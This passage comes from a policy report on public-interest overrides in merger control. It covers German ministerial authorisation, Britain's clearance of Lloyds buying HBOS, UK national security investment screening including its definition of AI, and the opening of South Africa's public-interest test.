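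The cases better support a narrower conclusion, that several authorisations relied on forecasts that were doubtful when the minister accepted them. In the E.ON case, the Monopolies Commission had identified the weak point in advance. The cases provide less evidence about non-economic aims. In 2008, for example, the minister let the university hospital in Greifswald take over a district hospital to preserve medical training in the region, and the commission agreed.

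### Should Germany narrow the grounds?

Budzinski and Stöhr want to remove two of the three statutory reasons for an authorisation: benefits to the economy as a whole and international competitiveness. They argue that these goals rarely conflict with competition. Effective competition tends to hold down prices and encourage innovation, so a merger that seriously weakens it is unlikely to help the economy.

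Employment is their main example. Companies often merge to cut costs, and Budzinski and Stöhr point out that three of the five usual kinds of merger savings depend on employing fewer people. Studies of completed mergers also tend to find job losses.

They are also doubtful about "national champions", companies that a government allows to dominate at home so that they can succeed abroad. Such a company may earn more from foreign customers, but domestic customers may pay more too, and other governments can retaliate by creating their own champions. Protection from domestic competitors may also make the company less efficient.

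Supporters of the economic grounds could answer that the Bundeskartellamt examines particular markets and may miss a benefit outside them. Budzinski and Stöhr would have a company with that complaint argue in court that the merger does not harm competition. An appeal helps if the Bundeskartellamt has made a mistake, but not if the harm is real and a larger benefit falls on people outside the market.

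They would keep the third reason, an overriding public interest. A democratic society may decide to pay an economic price for something else it values, they argue, provided that it knows the price. Applicants would have to prove four things:

1. The merger serves a goal that is demonstrably of overriding public interest.
2. Competition prevents or hinders the achievement of that goal.
3. Market power would achieve it better.
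4. The benefit outweighs the economic cost, and no less harmful measure would do as well.

Most past applicants would have struggled with the third step. Edeka, for instance, would have had to explain why a supermarket chain with more market power would protect employees' rights better than labour law could.

Budzinski and Stöhr would also move the decision from the minister to a court. The Monopolies Commission would publish an assessment of all four steps, and the court would follow it unless the applicants produced sufficient evidence to the contrary. They think judges are harder to lobby than a single politician and have more practice in weighing conflicting claims. They oppose letting parliament decide because members might trade their votes on a merger for votes on something else. Two opposition parties proposed a role for parliament in 2017. The Greens wanted the Bundestag to give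 an opinion that the minister could disregard only with the cabinet's consent, and the Left Party wanted parliament to replace the minister. The Bundestag rejected both proposals.

Defenders of the present system reply that a visible political override protects the Bundeskartellamt from political pressure. If a government wants a merger and has no lawful way to permit it, ministers may press officials to find that competition will not suffer. The public would then see what looked like an expert decision and never learn the real reason for it. If the minister can authorise the merger separately, the Bundeskartellamt can prohibit it on an honest assessment, and the minister has to take responsibility for overriding that decision.

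Budzinski and Stöhr accept much of this. They think a two-stage procedure is appropriate in principle, and the court they propose would keep the two stages separate. But they doubt a minister is the right person for the second stage. The Bundeskartellamt falls under the economics ministry, and its independence may suffer when the economics minister can overrule it.

However, if a court applied strict conditions, a government that expected to lose there might again have a reason to pressure the Bundeskartellamt, which is the problem the override is supposed to solve. We cannot tell from the record of authorisations how much of this pressure the present system prevents, because pressure that never occurs leaves no case to count. The record does show that openness alone has not made ministers cautious about accepting weak forecasts. Requiring applicants to prove the benefit, and having someone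 other than the ministry check afterwards whether it arrived, would address that weakness even if a politician still made the final decision.

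## How did Britain let Lloyds buy HBOS to protect financial stability?

In 2008 the British government let Lloyds TSB, one of the country's biggest banks, buy its competitor HBOS, although the competition authority had warned that the merger might substantially lessen competition. The government feared that HBOS would otherwise fail and damage the whole financial system. Financial stability was not a public-interest ground in British law when the banks announced the merger, so the government added it while the case was under way.

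### The Enterprise Act procedure

Britain used to judge mergers on a broad public-interest test, the Fair Trading Act 1973, which required officials to take into account everything that seemed relevant. From 1984 the government sent mergers for in-depth investigation mainly on competition grounds, and the Enterprise Act 2002 made competition the legal test. The CMA tells this history in Britain's contribution to the OECD's *Public Interest Considerations in Merger Control* (2016). The 2002 Act still lets a minister, the Secretary of State responsible for business, intervene on a short list of other grounds.

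In an ordinary merger case, the minister has no role. The competition authority does a short first review, and begins an in-depth investigation if it sees a realistic prospect that the merger will substantially lessen competition. In 2008 the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) did the first reviews and the Competition Commission did the in-depth investigations. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took over both jobs in 2014.

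A public-interest case has up to four steps:

1. Under section 42, the minister issues an intervention notice naming a public-interest ground that may be relevant to the merger.
2. Under section 44, the competition authority reports to the minister by a set date. It decides whether the merger may harm competition and summarises what others have told it about the public-interest ground. It may add its own advice on that ground but doesn't have to.
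3. Under section 45, the minister either refers the merger for in-depth investigation or clears it. The minister must accept the authority's findings on competition, and must treat any harm to competition as contrary to the public interest unless a relevant ground justifies it.
4. If the minister refers the merger, the authority investigates and reports again. The minister then makes the final decision and can prohibit the merger.

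At the start of 2008, the grounds listed in section 58 were national security and several media grounds, such as the accurate presentation of news and a sufficient range of views in newspapers. The minister can add a ground by order if both Houses of Parliament approve.

The minister can also issue an intervention notice on a ground that is not yet on the list, if he or she believes it should be. The minister must then add the ground by order as soon as practicable. Both Houses have to approve the order within 28 days, according to the Department for Business Enterprise and Regulatory Reform's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2008) on the financial-stability ground. Legislators therefore did not have to foresee every danger that a merger might create or prevent.

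The British power can stop a merger as well as save one, unlike German ministerial authorisation. In 2010, the media company News Corporation tried to buy the rest of the broadcaster BSkyB. The European Commission had no objection on competition grounds, but the British minister had intervened to protect media plurality, and the regulator Ofcom found that the purchase might harm plurality. News Corporation dropped the bid after a scandal about phone hacking by its journalists.

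Ministers have rarely intervened. The Lloyds case was the seventh intervention under the Act, after five in the defence industry and one in the media.

A British minister can also act earlier than a German one, by clearing a merger after the first review, before anyone has investigated it in depth.

### Six weeks in autumn 2008

Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS, which became Britain's largest provider of mortgages and savings accounts. In June 2008 it had a balance sheet of £681 billion but only £258 billion in customer deposits. It raised much of the rest by borrowing from other banks and investors, who became reluctant to lend during the financial crisis. HBOS shares fell from 963 pence in July 2007 to 154 pence on 9 October 2008.

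Lloyds and HBOS considered merging in 2006 but dropped the idea because of competition law, according to *Exceptional Approval of Major Mergers* (Forrester and Mahoney, 2009). They took it up again in the summer of 2008. On 18 September, three days after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, they announced that Lloyds would buy HBOS for about £12.2 billion in shares. Lloyds made its offer conditional on the merger not going to the Competition Commission, whose investigation could have taken 24 weeks.

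The business secretary, John Hutton, issued an intervention notice the same day. It named the stability of the UK financial system as a ground that ought to be on the list and gave the OFT until 24 October to report. That morning the chancellor, Alistair Darling, said on BBC radio that the government had decided to "waive the competition requirements" and would not revisit the matter. Darling had no legal power to make that decision, which belonged to Hutton.

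The crisis got worse while the OFT was reviewing the merger. On 8 October the government announced a £500 billion support package for the banking system. On 13 October it said it would invest £37 billion of new capital in Royal Bank of Scotland, Lloyds and HBOS, but Lloyds and HBOS would receive their part only if they merged. Lloyds reduced its offer for each HBOS share from 0.83 to 0.605 of a Lloyds share.

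Meanwhile, the government had put the new ground before Parliament on 7 October. The Lords approved it on 16 October and the Commons on 22 October. It came into force on 24 October, the day the OFT delivered its report. Peter Mandelson, who had replaced Hutton as business secretary, cleared the merger in a decision dated 31 October.

### What the competition authority found

The Office of Fair Trading's *Anticipated acquisition by Lloyds TSB plc of HBOS plc* (2008) gives many market shares only as ranges, to protect business secrets.

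| Market | Combined share of Lloyds and HBOS | Did the OFT see a realistic prospect of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal current accounts | 33% in Great Britain, 40–50% in Scotland | Yes, nationally and locally |
| Banking for small and medium-sized businesses | 20–30% in Great Britain, 40–50% in Scotland | Yes, in Scotland and in local areas |
| Mortgages | 20–30% | Yes, but a more marginal case |
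| Savings, personal loans and credit cards | 20–30% in each | No |

The main concern was that few people change banks. A bank with many settled customers can make more money by giving them poor terms than by offering better terms to attract new ones, because it would have to give existing customers at least some of the better terms too. The merger would add HBOS's settled customers to Lloyds's without increasing the number of people willing to switch, so Lloyds would have less reason to compete for those people.

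The OFT also thought customers would lose an unusually active competitor. HBOS had been winning more than its share of new current accounts, and several banks said they lost more customers to it than to any other competitor.

At this first stage the OFT had to find only a realistic prospect of harm, which can mean a probability below 50%. It said the Competition Commission might reach a different conclusion about current accounts and business banking after a full investigation. Mandelson cleared the merger without that investigation, so he had to weigh the danger to the financial system against competitive harm that nobody had measured properly.

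The OFT also had to decide what would have happened to HBOS without the merger. The banks argued that HBOS would have been, at best, a very weak competitor. The OFT replied that the government would not have let HBOS fail. It expected the state to support HBOS for a while and then either leave it independent or sell it to a buyer that raised no competition problem. The OFT therefore refused to apply the failing-firm defence.

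Lloyds offered no remedies, such as selling branches, because it said they would distract from stabilising the banks and might cause it to abandon the purchase. Lloyds and HBOS also argued that, under the law, the minister could accept commitments from them only if he would otherwise refer the merger. On this reading, once the minister decided that financial stability outweighed the harm to competition, he could no longer ask for anything to reduce that harm. A German minister, by contrast, can authorise a merger for its public benefits and require the sale of a subsidiary in the same decision.

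### The advice on financial stability

The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated banks, urged the government to clear the merger without an in-depth investigation.

The Bank of England argued that HBOS was too important to the financial system to be left in a weak position, and that Lloyds would strengthen it. Lloyds relied less on borrowing in financial markets and had safer loans. For example, 12% of HBOS's mortgage lending was for more than 90% of the property's value, compared with 8% at Lloyds. The Bank also warned that an unexpected delay could damage confidence in the government's whole response to the crisis. The FSA said that a sale to a private buyer was the best way to protect stability and that Lloyds was in the best position to make an offer quickly.

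The Treasury agreed and listed further benefits, including a better credit rating and new management for HBOS. It added that nobody should assume the two banks could get state capital on the same terms if they stayed separate.

Other responses were more qualified. Consumer Focus, a consumer body, accepted that a long investigation would not be in the public interest. But it thought the government might have done better to support HBOS as an independent bank, and worried that other industries would ask for similar treatment. Alex Salmond, Scotland's first minister, wanted the decision to reflect how much had changed since September. A competing insurer, whose name the OFT withheld, argued that the minister should permit no more harm to competition than stability required. In its view, protecting the mortgage market could not justify losing competition in insurance.

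The OFT passed all this on without advising Mandelson about financial stability. He accepted its findings on competition, as the law required, but concluded that the merger's benefits for financial stability outweighed them.

### The Merger Action Group goes to court

On 28 November, the last possible day, a newly formed association called the Merger Action Group asked the Competition Appeal Tribunal to quash Mandelson's decision. The tribunal, a specialist court for competition cases, applies the rules of judicial review in cases like this, so it could consider only whether the decision was lawful.

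The group's six members all lived in Scotland and had personal accounts with HBOS. Three also had business accounts there, and one owned HBOS shares. The Enterprise Act lets any "person aggrieved" by a decision challenge it. The government argued that a general interest in banking was not enough to qualify. The two banks, which had joined the case on the government's side, pointed out that millions of other customers could make the same complaint.

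In *Merger Action Group v Secretary of State* (2008), the Competition Appeal Tribunal called the group's right to sue "borderline" but accepted it. The merger had caused strong feeling in Scotland, nobody else had brought a challenge in time, and the judges did not want to limit such cases to people with a closer connection, such as competitors. They stressed that the circumstances were wholly exceptional. Even so, British customers got a hearing that the German restriction of 2017 would probably have denied them.

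The group had originally put forward five grounds, which the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Summary of Application under Section 120 of the Enterprise Act 2002* (2008) sets out:

- Ministers had settled the outcome in September, before the legal process had run.
- Mandelson had acted irrationally by disregarding what had changed since then, including the state's rescue of the banks.
- He had preferred the FSA's view of HBOS's competitive strength to the OFT's binding findings.
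- He had relied on a mistaken account of European state-aid law from the FSA.
- The decision was disproportionate because he had not looked into the harm to competition.

By the hearing, the group's barrister, Ian Forrester, had narrowed the case. He accepted that the minister was entitled to intervene and to add the new ground, and he did not ask the tribunal to decide how much trouble HBOS was in. He mainly argued that Mandelson had "fettered" his discretion. When Parliament gives a minister a choice, the minister must make it on the facts at the time, and cannot promise the result in advance or simply follow a colleague's orders. Forrester argued that statements by Darling and the prime minister, Gordon Brown, had left Mandelson no real choice.

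The tribunal agreed that the government had strongly favoured the merger from the start, but saw nothing unlawful in that. The Treasury was entitled to press its view on Mandelson, and would have failed in its duty if it had kept quiet. The issue was whether Mandelson had made up his own mind.

The government had good evidence on this point. David Saunders, a senior civil servant, said in a witness statement that officials had told Mandelson the OFT's competition findings bound him but he could still refer the merger. They gave Mandelson a detailed briefing on 28 October, and he spoke to the head of the OFT before deciding on the afternoon of 30 October. He had also told the Lords on 16 October that he had an open mind. Forrester did not dispute any of Saunders's evidence. The tribunal could rule for the group only if it concluded that the whole process was a sham, and Forrester was unwilling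 to say that it was.

The tribunal quickly rejected the remaining points. It found that Mandelson had treated the OFT's findings as binding and had only summarised what the FSA had said about competition and state aid. It also rejected the claim that he had ignored the bank rescue as an alternative to the merger. His officials had addressed this in their briefing, and the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA had all told him that HBOS needed both the rescue and the merger.

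The tribunal ruled on 10 December, twelve days after the group applied and two days before HBOS shareholders were due to vote. Forrester and Mahoney, who had represented the group, later praised this speed, noting that the fast procedure in the European courts took nine months to a year. They also thought the group had received far more documents than it would have in Brussels. But several hundred pages arrived one working day before the hearing, which made it hard for a small legal team to examine them properly.

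The result depended heavily on good records. Gaps in the files had counted against the German minister in the Edeka case, whereas Mandelson's officials had documented each step and addressed the obvious objections. Judicial review of this kind gives ministers a strong reason to collect evidence and listen to advice, but it protects much less against a government that follows the correct procedure to reach the result it wants. The tribunal never had to consider whether the merger was necessary to protect the financial system.

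### Did the merger prevent a collapse?

Almost everyone involved agreed that a disorderly failure of HBOS would have been disastrous. Depositors could have lost access to their money, and other banks might have failed too. The government had other ways to keep HBOS open, so we can't conclude that the merger prevented such a failure.

The government's formal assessment of the new ground didn't examine them. The Department for Business Enterprise and Regulatory Reform compared adding the ground with doing nothing, put no figure on the costs or benefits of either, and consulted nobody outside government. It dated the assessment 3 October, five days before the government announced its support for the banking system.

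There was probably no other private buyer. HBOS said that Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland were occupied with other purchases and that no foreign bank could move fast enough. The FSA confirmed that no other credible bidders existed at the time.

State support for an independent HBOS is a much stronger alternative. Britain had already nationalised the mortgage lender Northern Rock in February 2008. In September it split up another lender, Bradford & Bingley, taking over the mortgages and selling the branches and savings accounts to the Spanish bank Santander. Royal Bank of Scotland received state capital in October without having to merge. The government could have offered HBOS the same, and the OFT thought this was a realistic prospect if the merger did not go ahead.

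Part of the case for the merger was also circular. By late October HBOS clearly needed new capital, and the capital on offer depended on the merger, but the government itself had set that condition. The Treasury told the OFT in the same submission that the government would do "whatever is necessary" to maintain financial stability, which suggests it would not have let HBOS collapse if Lloyds had withdrawn.

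The merger's supporters have a better argument about the first few weeks. On 18 September the government had no general scheme for putting capital into banks, and the merger announcement gave HBOS's lenders some reason to expect repayment. The Bank of England told the OFT that the announcement had cut short the loss of confidence. But HBOS still needed secret loans from the Bank, which began on 1 October 2008 and peaked at £25.4 billion. The Bank revealed them in November 2009.

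Announcing the merger may therefore have helped to prevent a collapse in September, but from October HBOS also relied on emergency loans. It is harder to show that the clearance on 31 October was still necessary, since by then the government had a working method of rescuing banks. Cancelling the merger then would have been risky, because investors expected it and might have panicked. The government had partly created that risk through its promises six weeks earlier.

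The merger had one advantage for taxpayers over a purely public rescue, which was that Lloyds's shareholders took on part of HBOS's losses that the state would otherwise have had to cover. But this weakened Lloyds, so it is doubtful how much it helped the stability of the financial system as a whole.

### What happened to the merged bank

The purchase went through in January 2009, and the new company took the name Lloyds Banking Group. HBOS lost £10.8 billion before tax in 2008. The Treasury had told the OFT that the state might own 44% of the merged bank if existing shareholders bought none of the new shares, and the state ended up with about 43%. The government sold its last shares in May 2017. It had put in £20.3 billion and got back about £21.2 billion, not counting the cost of borrowing the money.

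European state-aid law later restored some of the lost competition. In November 2009 the European Commission approved the British government's support for Lloyds on the condition that the bank sell a business with at least 600 branches and 4.6% of the personal current account market. That share was about a third of the 14 percentage points that Lloyds had gained from the merger. Lloyds turned the branches into a separate bank, TSB, and began selling its shares to the public in 2014. Banco Sabadell, the Spanish bank that BBVA later tried to buy, took over TSB in 2015.

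TSB took a long time to set up. In 2011 Lloyds still had about 30% of personal current accounts, and the Independent Commission on Banking, which the government had set up to review the industry, wanted the new bank to be a stronger competitor than the European Commission had required. British merger law had produced no remedy, so customers depended on a condition that the European Commission imposed under state aid law a year after the government cleared the merger. The Commission would not have imposed it if Lloyds had not needed state aid.

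The CMA gave a mixed verdict in its contribution to the OECD. It cited a 2013 article by an academic, Graham, who called the Lloyds merger and two media cases "a cautionary tale" for people who want merger control to serve more goals, and warned that such interventions encourage lobbying. But the CMA also thought the Lloyds case showed that the Act could cope with an extreme emergency. The government had switched off merger control altogether in the Bradford & Bingley rescue, whereas for Lloyds the OFT still examined the merger and published its findings. The CMA has an interest here, as ministers can overrule it on any ground that Parliament adds. But its point about publication is a good one, because anyone who reads the OFT's report can see what harm to competition the government was prepared to accept.

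The CMA also wrote that the minister had decided against an investigation before the new ground was added. According to the tribunal's more reliable account, the notice came before the ground existed, but the decision came a week after the ground took effect. Still, Darling's interview on the first day could easily have given people the impression that the decision had already been made.

### A second new ground in 2020

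A public-interest ground that Parliament adds stays on the list until someone removes it. Financial stability is still there, although the government introduced it for a single merger.

When the American drug company Pfizer tried to buy its British competitor AstraZeneca in 2014, some politicians wanted to add another public-interest ground, to protect research and development in Britain. The CMA replied that it could already consider harm to research in its ordinary competition review, and the government did not add the ground.

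The government used the power again during the COVID-19 pandemic. The *Enterprise Act 2002 (Specification of Additional Section 58 Consideration) Order 2020* added the need to maintain Britain's ability to combat public health emergencies and reduce their effects to the public-interest grounds for intervening in mergers. A minister could then intervene if, for example, a foreign company tried to buy an important British maker of vaccines or ventilators and might move production abroad. Unlike the financial-stability ground, which had helped a merger go through, this one seems more likely to be used against mergers.

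Parliament also had less control over the timing than in 2008, when Mandelson told the Lords that he could not decide the Lloyds case until they and the Commons had approved the new ground. The public-health order came into force on 23 June 2020, the day after it reached Parliament. A Commons committee debated it on 8 July and the Lords on 15 July, according to the UK Parliament's reading list for the order (2020). Parliament could still have rejected the order, but for about three weeks ministers could use a ground that neither House had approved.

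## How does Britain weigh national security in mergers?

In the Lloyds case, the British government used a public-interest ground to let a merger through, but it has mostly used national security to stop mergers that competition law might have allowed, or to attach conditions to them. Ministers did this under the Enterprise Act until 2022. They now use the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which also lets the government give orders to the CMA.

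### Security cases under the Enterprise Act

Ministers issued 16 intervention notices on national security grounds between 2004 and 2021. Five came before the Lloyds case and one followed in 2009. The other ten came from 2017 onwards, partly because the government had become more worried about Chinese ownership of technology companies.

In a typical case, a foreign company wanted to buy a supplier to the armed forces or the emergency services. The competition authority had few or no concerns, but the Ministry of Defence objected. The buyer then offered undertakings, which are binding promises that a minister can accept instead of ordering an in-depth investigation. Some undertakings protected supply, for example by requiring the company to keep making and servicing equipment in Britain. Others required security-cleared British directors or kept sensitive information from the new owner's staff.

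Lloyds had offered no remedies, but buyers in the security cases had a reason to offer them, because the minister might otherwise order an investigation.

These promises could be fairly modest. In 2019 the American private-equity firm Advent bought Cobham, a British maker of aerospace equipment. Advent promised to protect sensitive government information, honour existing contracts and warn the government before selling parts of the business. These promises did not prevent Advent from selling several of Cobham's main divisions within about two years.

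The Enterprise Act also missed some small companies, because a minister could normally intervene only if the target had a large enough turnover or the merger created a large enough share of supply. A start-up with valuable research and few sales might meet neither test. In July 2020 the government lowered the thresholds for companies working on artificial intelligence, cryptographic authentication and advanced materials.

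### NVIDIA and Arm

NVIDIA's attempt to buy Arm was the closest thing to an AI case under the Enterprise Act. NVIDIA makes the chips used to train most large AI models. Arm, based in Cambridge, licenses its processor designs to much of the chip industry. In September 2020, NVIDIA agreed to buy Arm from the Japanese investment group SoftBank for about $40 billion.

The digital secretary issued an intervention notice on NVIDIA's proposed purchase of Arm in April 2021, on the ground of national security. The CMA reported in July that the merger might substantially lessen competition in four markets. *Proposed acquisition of Arm Limited by NVIDIA Corporation*, a notice from the digital department (DCMS), lists them as data centres, the "Internet of Things", cars and gaming. NVIDIA had offered commitments about its future behaviour, but DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the CMA thought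 they would not solve the problem. A chip designer could disadvantage its customers' products in ways that are hard to detect, such as by giving the customers technical help a little late.

The minister could then order an in-depth investigation on both competition and security grounds, or return the case to the CMA to investigate on competition alone, as the CMA (2021) set out in August. On 16 November Nadine Dorries, who had become digital secretary in September, ordered the in-depth investigation on both grounds. The government had meanwhile assessed the security risks separately, and SCL's *DCMS Secretary asks competition regulator to carry out further investigation* reports that she relied on evidence from several departments. The public notices gave few details of the threat.

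A four-person CMA group had 24 weeks to report to her, with a possible extension of eight, according to ITPro's *UK gov orders in-depth probe into Nvidia-ARM takeover*. One question for the group was whether the merger "may be expected to operate against the public interest", taking only competition and national security into account (UK Government, 2021). The CMA would have had to give a view on security as well as competition.

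Britain never ruled on NVIDIA's purchase of Arm. NVIDIA and SoftBank called off the deal on 8 February 2022, citing regulatory difficulties. By then the Federal Trade Commission had sued to block it in the United States and the European Commission had opened an in-depth investigation, so the British security review was at most a minor cause of the deal's collapse.

Competition and security concerns also seem to have favoured the same outcome. According to the OECD note, competitive markets can support security by reducing dependence on a single supplier, and a neutral Arm served both goals. The security ground would have mattered more if the CMA had found no harm to competition or had accepted NVIDIA's commitments. The case therefore shows little about how a minister would have resolved a conflict between the two. It also concerned control over chip designs, not whether AI systems themselves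 are dangerous.

### How the 2021 Act works

The National Security and Investment Act took effect on 4 January 2022. It removed national security from the grounds on which a minister can intervene under the Enterprise Act, as DWF's *CMA updates merger guidance* explains. It left the media, financial-stability and public-health grounds in place.

Under the new Act, anyone who wants to buy more than 25% of a company active in one of 17 sensitive sectors must notify the government and wait for approval. A purchase completed without approval is void. Buyers in other sectors can notify voluntarily, and many do, because the government can otherwise open a review up to five years after completion. The rules apply to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

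A review has up to three steps, with time limits that White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) sets out:

1. After accepting a notification, the government has 30 working days to clear the purchase or call it in. It can call in a purchase only if it reasonably suspects a risk to national security.
2. A call-in starts a detailed assessment of another 30 working days. The government can add 45 more, and further time if the buyer agrees.
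3. The government ends the case with a final notification, which clears the purchase, or a final order, which imposes conditions, blocks the purchase or requires the buyer to undo it.

To make a final order, the minister must be satisfied that a risk to national security is more likely than not, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. The Act doesn't define national security.

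The National Security and Investment Act 2021 has no turnover threshold, and it covers assets as well as companies. The government first used it to block a deal in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. The technology could help machines interpret images, and the government thought it might have military uses. Ordinary merger control would probably not have covered a university licence.

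The Investment Security Unit handles these cases. It began in the business department but moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. HFW's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024) explains that the move was meant to give the prime minister's office more oversight. Louise Haigh took over the decisions in July 2026 as Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior post in the Cabinet Office.

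### When a purchase counts as an AI case

AI is one of the 17 sectors, but its legal definition is narrower than the name suggests. *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence*, part of the regulations under the Act, defines AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret that data by approximating cognitive abilities such as reasoning or planning, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions.

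A company that researches AI, or develops products that use it, falls within the sector only if it does so for at least one of these purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

A company that trained a language model only to draft letters would probably fall outside the definition. A frontier AI developer would be harder to exclude, because a general-purpose model that can find flaws in software has an obvious use in cyber security. The government could still call in a purchase for review even if notification wasn't mandatory.

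The government wants to replace these purposes with a test based on what companies do to AI systems. Pinsent Masons' *National security merger screening changes proposed in the UK* describes the first draft, from July 2025, which would have covered companies that develop AI systems, test their safety or security, or research capabilities that might endanger people. Under that draft, the sale of a firm that tests AI models for dangerous abilities could have needed the government's permission.

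Some respondents thought the draft would catch routine business. The UK Government accepted much of this criticism in its *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), published in March. The new definition will focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and leave out most that only use them. The government also promised to reconsider which kinds of testing are directly connected to national security. Some respondents asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the government did not say it would adopt one.

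The changes need secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an existing Act. That legislation was still pending in late September 2026, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI.

### How often the government intervenes

The government clears most purchases without a detailed assessment. In the year to March 2026 it reviewed 1,220 notifications and called in 54 (4.4%) for detailed assessment, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It also called in six purchases that nobody had notified.

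| Year to March | Notifications received | Call-ins | Allowed with conditions | Blocked or undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 906 | 41 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1,143 | 56 | 16 | 1 |
| 2026 | 1,324 | 60 | 8 | 1 |

The government blocked five deals in the year to March 2023, more than in the following three years combined. Its only block in the latest year stopped a Chinese-backed purchase of assets from Versarien, a British company that develops graphene. *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chinese investors were involved in 2% of the notifications the government accepted that year but 30% of call-ins. British investors were involved in 52% of call-ins and five of the nine final orders, so a British buyer cannot assume that the government will leave its purchase alone.

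The conditions resemble the old undertakings. In 2025, for example, the government required the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience to keep manufacturing in and supplying from Britain. For ESCO Maritime, it required an approved plan for complying with American arms-export rules, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Other orders restrict who can enter a site or see its data.

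At least one final order has involved the AI sector. The Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) records final orders in every mandatory sector except synthetic biology and transport. It also links AI to 29% (about ten) of the 35 cases that ended in a final notification, so AI purchases seem to attract attention more often than they lead to restrictions. The report doesn't match its sector totals to individual purchases, and one purchase can belong to several sectors, so an "AI" order may have concerned a defence company that also used AI.

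In the year to March 2026, the government called in at least one AI purchase, but Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) does not list AI among the sectors with final orders. Advanced materials had the most final orders, with five, followed by data infrastructure with three.

Enforcement has been light. The Act allows fines of up to £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher, for completing a purchase without a required approval. The government identified 42 potential offences in the latest year and, as in earlier years, fined nobody. It instead asked the companies to show they had taken steps to prevent a recurrence.

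### The power to direct the CMA

Investment screening can normally only restrict a purchase, but section 31 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* gives the minister a separate power that could override a CMA prohibition. The minister may direct the CMA "to do, or not to do, anything" under the merger part of the Enterprise Act if they reasonably consider this necessary and proportionate to prevent, remedy or reduce a risk to national security. The CMA must obey regardless of its other duties.

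Suppose Britain has two makers of submarine sonar and one is about to fail. The other offers to buy it, but the CMA intends to prohibit the merger because it would leave the navy with a single supplier. The minister might think that losing the failing company's engineers would be worse. Section 31 would apparently allow the minister to clear the purchase on security grounds and then direct the CMA not to prohibit it. That would make section 31 a public-interest override of the same kind as the German ministerial authorisation.

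The minister could also use the power to settle smaller conflicts. If the CMA wanted the merged company to sell a factory that did secret work, the minister could tell the CMA to choose a different remedy.

Section 31 refers only to "a risk to national security" and does not specify where the risk must come from, so it seems to cover the sonar example, in which the danger comes from the merger not happening. A court might still read it more narrowly, because the rest of the Act deals mainly with dangers that a purchase creates.

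The minister can use the power only after making a final order or giving a final notification, so the purchase must already have been called in. The minister must consult the CMA first and publish the direction, but section 31 does not require published reasons, an independent opinion or a vote in Parliament. In these respects the power has fewer safeguards than the procedure the government followed for Lloyds. It applies only to mergers, so it could not permit an agreement between companies that stay separate.

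The government appears never to have used the power. Any direction would have to be public, and none seems to have come to light.

### What changed when security got its own law

The main gain was expertise, because the CMA's economists and lawyers know how to analyse a market but are poorly placed to judge what a foreign intelligence service might do with a company's data. The OECD note argues that concerns which depend on intelligence or geopolitical judgment belong with governments or specialised bodies. In its first review of an Enterprise Act case, the competition authority could do little more than pass on what the Ministry of Defence had told it.

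The government also reviews far more purchases, calling in 60 in one year compared with 16 security interventions in the whole history of the older system. It usually clears harmless purchases within 30 working days of accepting the notification, although accepting a mandatory notification now takes 11 working days on average. Difficult cases are still slow, with a median of 122 working days, or nearly six months, from notification to final order in the latest year.

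Outsiders lost much of their ability to check the result. Under the Enterprise Act, the public learned of a case when the minister issued the intervention notice, and the competition authority's findings normally became public. In the NVIDIA case, the government published a summary of the CMA's first report early, on the CMA's advice that this would increase transparency. The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) explains that the new Act requires no publication about an individual purchase before a final order. In the latest year, 44 cases ended in a final notification, and the government did not have to explain publicly what its concerns had been or why it dropped them.

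Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how a buyer could misuse a technology might help others misuse it, which would be a serious concern with dangerous AI capabilities. But secrecy makes it harder to tell a good security argument from a weak one, or from an attempt to protect domestic industry. The RUSI commentary finds that the government's practical concerns already go far beyond traditional national security and include keeping useful production in Britain.

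The old procedure also covered competition and security in one decision, with an independent report on at least the competition issues. Now the CMA and the Investment Security Unit review the same purchase separately. They can share confidential information and are likely to coordinate their conditions, but neither has to publish a comparison of the purchase's harm to competition and its benefit to security. In the sonar example, nobody independent of the government would have to test the claim that the engineers were irreplaceable.

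Courts can fill only part of this gap. The government ordered the investment company LetterOne to sell a regional broadband business because of LetterOne's ties to Russian shareholders. LetterOne challenged the order, but the High Court rejected the challenge in 2024, giving considerable weight to the government's assessment of the risk. A company challenging such an order may also have to argue its case without seeing all the evidence against it, because British law lets courts consider secret material in closed hearings.

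## How does South African law build public interest into every merger review?

South Africa's competition authorities must judge a merger's effect on jobs, ownership and other public interests in the same review in which they judge its effect on competition. They do this automatically, whereas in Germany the companies must apply for it and in Britain a minister must intervene first. The duty applies to every merger the authorities consider, which mostly means those above certain size thresholds. Those thresholds rose on 1 May 2026, according to Bizcommunity's *Higher thresholds, broader scope*.

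### Saving a harmful merger, stopping a harmless one

Section 12A of the Competition Act 1998 requires the authorities to answer up to three questions. Acts Online's *Competition Act, 1998* (1998) has the current text:

1. Is the merger likely to substantially prevent or lessen competition?
2. If so, is it likely to bring technological or efficiency gains that outweigh this harm and that the companies would probably not achieve otherwise?
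3. Can the merger be justified on substantial public-interest grounds?

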